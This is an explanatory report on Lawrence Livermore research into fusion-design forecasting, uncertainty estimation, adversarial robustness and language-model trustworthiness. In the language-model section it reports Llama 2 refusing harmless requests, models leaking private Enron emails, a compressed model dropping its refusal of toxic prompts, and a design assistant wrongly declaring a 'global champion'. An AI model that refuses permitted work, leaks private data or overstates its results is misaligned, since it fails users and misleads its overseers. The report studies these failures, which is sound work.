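| C | 74% | 1.9 to 8.6 megajoules |

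Design C's good shots could beat design A's, but its bad ones would be worse and it would fail to ignite more often. A designer who looked only at the best case could easily choose the wrong design. The team suggests including the range of outcomes in a partly automated search for designs that still work when things go wrong.

There is little public evidence that such forecasts have changed what NIF fires. *Harnessing exascale and machine learning to advance fusion energy science* (Humbird, 2025) describes Project IceCap, which builds on the 2022 forecast to design robust, high-yield implosions. This shows that Livermore is working on using forecasts to choose designs, but not that a forecast has led to a successful one. Livermore does not credit machine learning for the April 2025 record.

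Kustowski and colleagues suggest that their simulations could also help to judge upgrades to the laser, and note that performance may level off after an upgrade. Livermore plans to raise the laser's maximum energy to 2.6 megajoules, which it says would make yields above 30 megajoules possible. But a forecast for a much more powerful laser would depend even more heavily on the assumption that the flaws stay the same.

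### JointDiff, an alternative to the Monte Carlo step

Markov chain Monte Carlo is one of the weaker parts of the method. *A Joint Diffusion Approach to Multi-Modal Inference in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Jones, Kunimune and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a mixture of images and single measurements, the technique is slow and sensitive to the choice of priors, and sometimes fails to converge on an answer. The paper's alternative, JointDiff, is a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove random noise that has been added to training examples, and can then produce new examples starting from pure noise.

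JointDiff is trained on a simulation's inputs and outputs together, with random parts of them hidden. A researcher can then supply whatever is known and have the network generate the rest. The network can act as a surrogate for the simulation, predicting outputs from inputs, or it can generate flaws that could explain the measurements from a shot, which the 2022 forecast did with Monte Carlo. Each run gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of the answers shows how uncertain they are.

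Jones and colleagues trained it on 443,610 simulations, but these came from a much simpler model than HYDRA. The simpler model treats the capsule's shell as 200 connected pistons pushing inward. Each simulation has 28 inputs, 12 single-number outputs and neutron images from three directions.

They tested JointDiff on 986 simulations it had not seen. Working backward from outputs to inputs, it accounted for 97% to almost 100% of the variation in each input. The true value fell within two standard deviations of its average answer 93.7% of the time, close to the 95.5% expected from a bell curve. Its uncertainties are therefore about right on average, although a little too narrow.

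The tests also showed that without the images from one of the two side views, the error in one kind of uneven compression rose tenfold, while other inputs hardly changed. Other equipment at NIF often blocks one of those views, so the result could help researchers decide which measurements to protect.

The test on real shots is harder to interpret because nobody knows their true flaws. Jones and colleagues gave JointDiff the measurements from eight NIF shots, including N221204, without any further training. It inferred the flaws, then used them to predict the measurements again. Most of the predictions matched reasonably well, but the down-scatter ratio matched less well and the images lost some detail. The test shows only that the inferred flaws are consistent with the data. It is not a forecast, because JointDiff was given the same measurements it then predicted.

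Jones and colleagues do not report a direct comparison with Monte Carlo on the same shots, which would show whether JointDiff can replace it. Unlike Monte Carlo, JointDiff does not yet account for measurement errors in the experiments. The researchers plan to retrain it on HYDRA simulations and experimental data.

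## Research on whether machine-learning models can be trusted

JointDiff's uncertainties were about right on simulated implosions, but nobody could check them on real shots, whose true flaws are unknown. This problem is often harder in national-security uses of machine learning, where people rely on a model in conditions different from those it learned from, sometimes with no experiment to correct it. LLNL's *Evaluating Trust and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks of a model, "can we still rely on its answer?"

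Livermore's researchers have studied whether machine-learning models can be trusted by measuring a model's uncertainty, testing it on deliberately altered inputs, and scoring language models for qualities such as truthfulness and privacy.

### The Data Science Institute

Livermore's hub for this kind of work is the Data Science Institute, which the lab founded in early 2018 as the successor to a 2013 data science initiative. The institute runs seminars, reading groups and a consulting service, publishes data sets and trains people, but it "does not directly fund research projects" (Auten, 2023, *Celebrating the DSI's first five years*). Thousands of students apply each year for about 30 places on its 12-week summer internship. By May 2023, more than 150 had completed it, and Livermore had offered nearly 30 of them staff jobs.

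The institute has also influenced LDRD, which does fund research, through its council, which helped get data scientists onto the committees that review LDRD proposals. According to Auten, those committees previously had none, even as more proposals relied on data science. The review that chose the cognitive simulation project for fiscal 2018 predated the institute, so it very likely included no data scientists.

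Bhavya Kailkhura, a staff scientist and council member, leads the institute's work on safe and responsible AI. He is an author of three of the four main papers discussed below. In LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he divides AI risks into deliberate attacks, such as planting false training data, and mistakes by users who misjudge where a system will fail. His team works with Livermore's specialists in materials, explosives and biology to develop ways to stress-test models.

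### Uncertainty from changing reference points

A neural network gives an answer to any input, however unlike its training data. A common way to estimate how reliable that answer is uses a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions are similar where they had plenty of training data and tend to differ elsewhere, so a large difference suggests that the answer may be unreliable. But an ensemble usually needs 10 to 20 networks, which takes a lot of computation when each one is large.

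*Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) reports a way to produce disagreement between networks with less computation. The researchers gave several networks the same starting weights but subtracted a different constant from all of each network's inputs. Although this shift adds no information, the trained networks differed slightly, and they differed most where data were missing.

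The explanation comes from the theory of very wide networks. There, the influence of one training example on the prediction for another input depends on the dot product of the two inputs. Subtracting a constant c changes that product:

(x₁ − c)·(x₂ − c) = x₁·x₂ − c·(x₁ + x₂ − c)

Each shift therefore makes the network generalize from its examples in a slightly different way.

The team's method, Δ-UQ, gets nearly the same effect from a single network. Instead of the input x, the network receives a reference point c, called an anchor, and the difference x − c. During training, each example is paired with anchors drawn at random from the training data, and the correct answer is the same for all of them. To make a prediction, the user runs the network with K anchors, usually 10 to 20. The average is the answer, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty:

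μ = (1/K) Σ f(cₖ, x − cₖ)

σ = √[ Σ (f(cₖ, x − cₖ) − μ)² / (K − 1) ]

In an example with invented numbers, the training inputs lie between 1 and 4, and the user chooses the anchors 1, 2 and 4. The two new inputs are 2.5, which is inside that range, and 9, which is far outside it.

| Anchor | Network receives for x = 2.5 | Output | Network receives for x = 9 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1.5 | 10.1 | 1 and 8 | 14 |
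| 2 | 2 and 0.5 | 9.9 | 2 and 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 and −1.5 | 10.0 | 4 and 5 | 22 |
| Result | | 10.0 ± 0.1 | | 18 ± 4 |

In training, the network learned to give consistent answers near 2.5 whatever the anchor. It had no such training near 9, so its answers there vary more from anchor to anchor, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested Δ-UQ on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Given one heavily blurred image and one ordinary one, Δ-UQ assigned the higher uncertainty to the blurred image 97.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a deep ensemble. The team had found that blurring or cropping the anchors improved performance, so the network had probably been exposed to blur before, which may have made this test somewhat easy.

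They also compared the network's confidence with its accuracy on images damaged in 16 ways. The average gap was 4.4 percentage points for Δ-UQ, 8.8 for a deep ensemble and 19.4 for an ordinary network. On the Brier score, another measure of how good the probabilities are, Δ-UQ and the ensemble were nearly equal (0.887 and 0.888, where lower is better).

In the last test, each method had to find the highest point of a mathematical function in a few dozen tries, using its own uncertainty estimates to choose the next point to try. Δ-UQ came first on all 20 functions, and its lead was often largest on those with eight variables. Of the tests, this one is the closest to fusion design, because a designer choosing the next shot faces a similar problem, but the functions are exact formulas with no unknown physics.

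The method cannot detect unknown physics, because the spread shows only whether the network's answers are consistent. A surrogate that has learned HYDRA's mistakes can repeat them for every anchor, with a low estimated uncertainty. Thiagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the training data could affect the uncertainties.

LDRD supported this work through two exploratory research projects, 21-ERD-028 and 22-ERD-006. A follow-up, *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), adapts anchoring to networks that work on linked data, such as the atoms in a molecule.

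### Robustness to altered images

Unfamiliar inputs can also come from an adversary. Small changes to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier name the wrong object. The main defense is adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging permitted change to each training image and then teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly:

minimize over θ: average of [ max over |δ| ≤ 8/255 of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

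Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. The limit of 8/255 means no pixel value can change by more than about 3% of its range.

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Networks classify the unaltered images almost perfectly, but in early 2024 the best accuracy on images altered to fool the network was only 71%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

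They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, which came from seven image generators of differing quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. The main one has this form:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, while E is the error that remains however large they get. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

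The formulas showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for its training data. With the same training budget, a network less than a third of its size (79 million weights instead of 267 million) reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about one point higher. The team's best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

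But the formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching it would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because the best network took only a little over 10^21 calculations to train, so the prediction extends the trend about a billionfold. It is much safer to conclude that reaching the ceiling is impractical, since that would hold even if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

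To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. They got about 64% right on average, a figure calculated from the published totals. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, which gives a human score of 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on only three people, all of whom knew the project, and because the assumption makes their score an upper limit.

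The more convincing finding is that some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. The team judged 727 of them invalid, based on answers from the three people and GPT-4. In 39% of these, the change had produced a recognizable picture of something else, and most of the people misclassified it in the same way the network did. To get a perfect score on the benchmark, a network would therefore have to give answers that people would consider wrong.

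Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. The human score had to rise, since the team had removed images that people found hard. The gap between the two stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people, though they can explain why neither scores 100%.

The paper credits LDRD project 23-ERD-030. It covers one small data set and one family of networks, and its authors say others should test the trends more broadly. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cited the study.

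### Language models, before and after compression

LLNL presents two other papers from the same 2024 conference under the heading "Can We Trust LLMs?" (large language models). The larger, *TrustLLM* by Sun, Huang and colleagues, is a collaboration of 45 institutions led by Lehigh University, with Kailkhura as the Livermore author. *TrustLLM* reviews about 600 papers, identifies eight dimensions of trustworthiness, and tests 16 models on six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It discusses the other two, transparency and accountability, without scoring them, although LLNL describes all eight as tested.

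More capable models were generally more trustworthy, and proprietary models generally did better than open ones. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, came close to the proprietary models, partly because it refused too many requests, including harmless ones. GPT-4 was the best at recognizing stereotypes, but its accuracy was only 65%. Some models revealed private information when tested on emails from the energy company Enron.

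In a test of whether models could correctly identify their own capabilities, GPT-4 scored 84.5%, the largest Llama 2 model 32%, and ChatGPT 25%. If a model is often wrong about what it can do, its warnings about its own mistakes are a poor guide to whether to rely on an answer.

LDRD support for *TrustLLM* cannot be confirmed. The acknowledgments credit Kailkhura's work to Livermore's operating contract and name no LDRD project.

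The second paper concerns compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs and so matters to any organization that wants to run models on its own limited hardware. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applies five compression methods to three leading models and scores the results on eight dimensions of trust. Some of the methods use pruning, which removes weights. Others use quantization, which stores every weight less precisely, with 8, 4 or 3 bits instead of 16.

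Pruning away half the weights cost more than five points on at least three measures. Quantization did much better, down to a limit. These are the results for a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights, where GPTQ and AWQ are two quantization methods:

| Version | Loss in general knowledge | Largest loss in trust |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | under 3 points | under 3 points |
| 4-bit | under 5 points | under 5 points |
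| 3-bit, AWQ | about 3 points | about 10 points (fairness) |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | about 8 points | about 50 points (toxicity) |

The last row has the most important result. After that compression, the model had largely stopped following instructions, including the instruction to avoid toxic content. It responded to 80% of the prompts in the toxicity test, whereas it had refused many more before. An engineer who checked only general knowledge would see a modest loss and might well accept the model.

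Some scores improved after compression. The ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 at 4 bits with GPTQ. *Decoding Compressed Trust* attributes the increase to hidden abilities that moderate compression brings out, but part of it may be because the 4-bit model refused fewer questions in some of the ethics tests. Refusals can also raise scores. The 8-bit model looked fairer in one test mainly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

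These compression methods use a small random sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and changing the sample could move a 3-bit GPTQ model's scores by as much as 15 points. Two copies compressed in the same way may therefore differ in trustworthiness, so each needs its own test.

The acknowledgments name LDRD project "23-ER-030", almost certainly a misprint for 23-ERD-030, which also funded the robustness study.

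The models in both papers are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The warning about compression has held up better. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) examines a newer way to save computing, shortening the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This typically worsened at least one aspect of trustworthiness, but the damage depended on the method, and one version stayed close to the original on all three measures.

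### From public benchmarks to national-security use

All four papers use public data or mathematical test functions. None tests a model on a weapons problem or on classified information, and their authors don't claim that the scores would carry over to such uses. Sun and colleagues, who come closest to addressing high-consequence use, write that their tests include no rigorous certification and may not reflect a model's worst-case behavior. Certification means proving that a system stays within set limits for every permitted input. The largest networks in a recent certification contest had millions of weights, far fewer than a language model.

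A model that does perfectly in testing can still do much worse in the worst case than it typically does. If it passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for sorting documents but not for a decision about a warhead. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests, and an adversary will try to make them differ.

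*TrustLDM* (2026) notes that fixed public benchmarks, including *TrustLLM*, are also vulnerable to data leakage, in which a model has already seen the test material during training. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a call for better methods from the research funder Schmidt Sciences, adds that evaluations often fail when conditions change, when an interaction is long or when the model uses tools.

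The compression study gives the most concrete reason for doubt, because a model's score on one public benchmark did not reveal its collapse on another. A public score is even less likely to predict performance on a classified task, where the data and consequences are different. Bad results probably carry over to other tasks better than good ones. If a classifier fails on tiny pictures of cats and trucks, there is no reason to expect it to succeed on harder images, but passing shows only that it can handle that test.

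Kailkhura says of language models, "You have to look at how the model performs in all the metrics". For national-security use, he proposes developing the tests with specialists who know the task. This is sensible, but it means the most relevant results may never be public.

A newer Livermore project tests the models that organizations plan to use. In April 2026, the laboratory and the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office introduced an AI testbed (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). The testbed runs simulated attacks on uploaded models to help utilities, grid operators and their suppliers find weaknesses (SC Media, *DOE, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory partner on AI testbed*).

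Such tests still need something to compare a model's answer with. When Livermore's design assistant mistakenly declared a "global champion" in 2026, researchers could check its claim against conventional searches. They may not have a comparison like that for a new classified problem.
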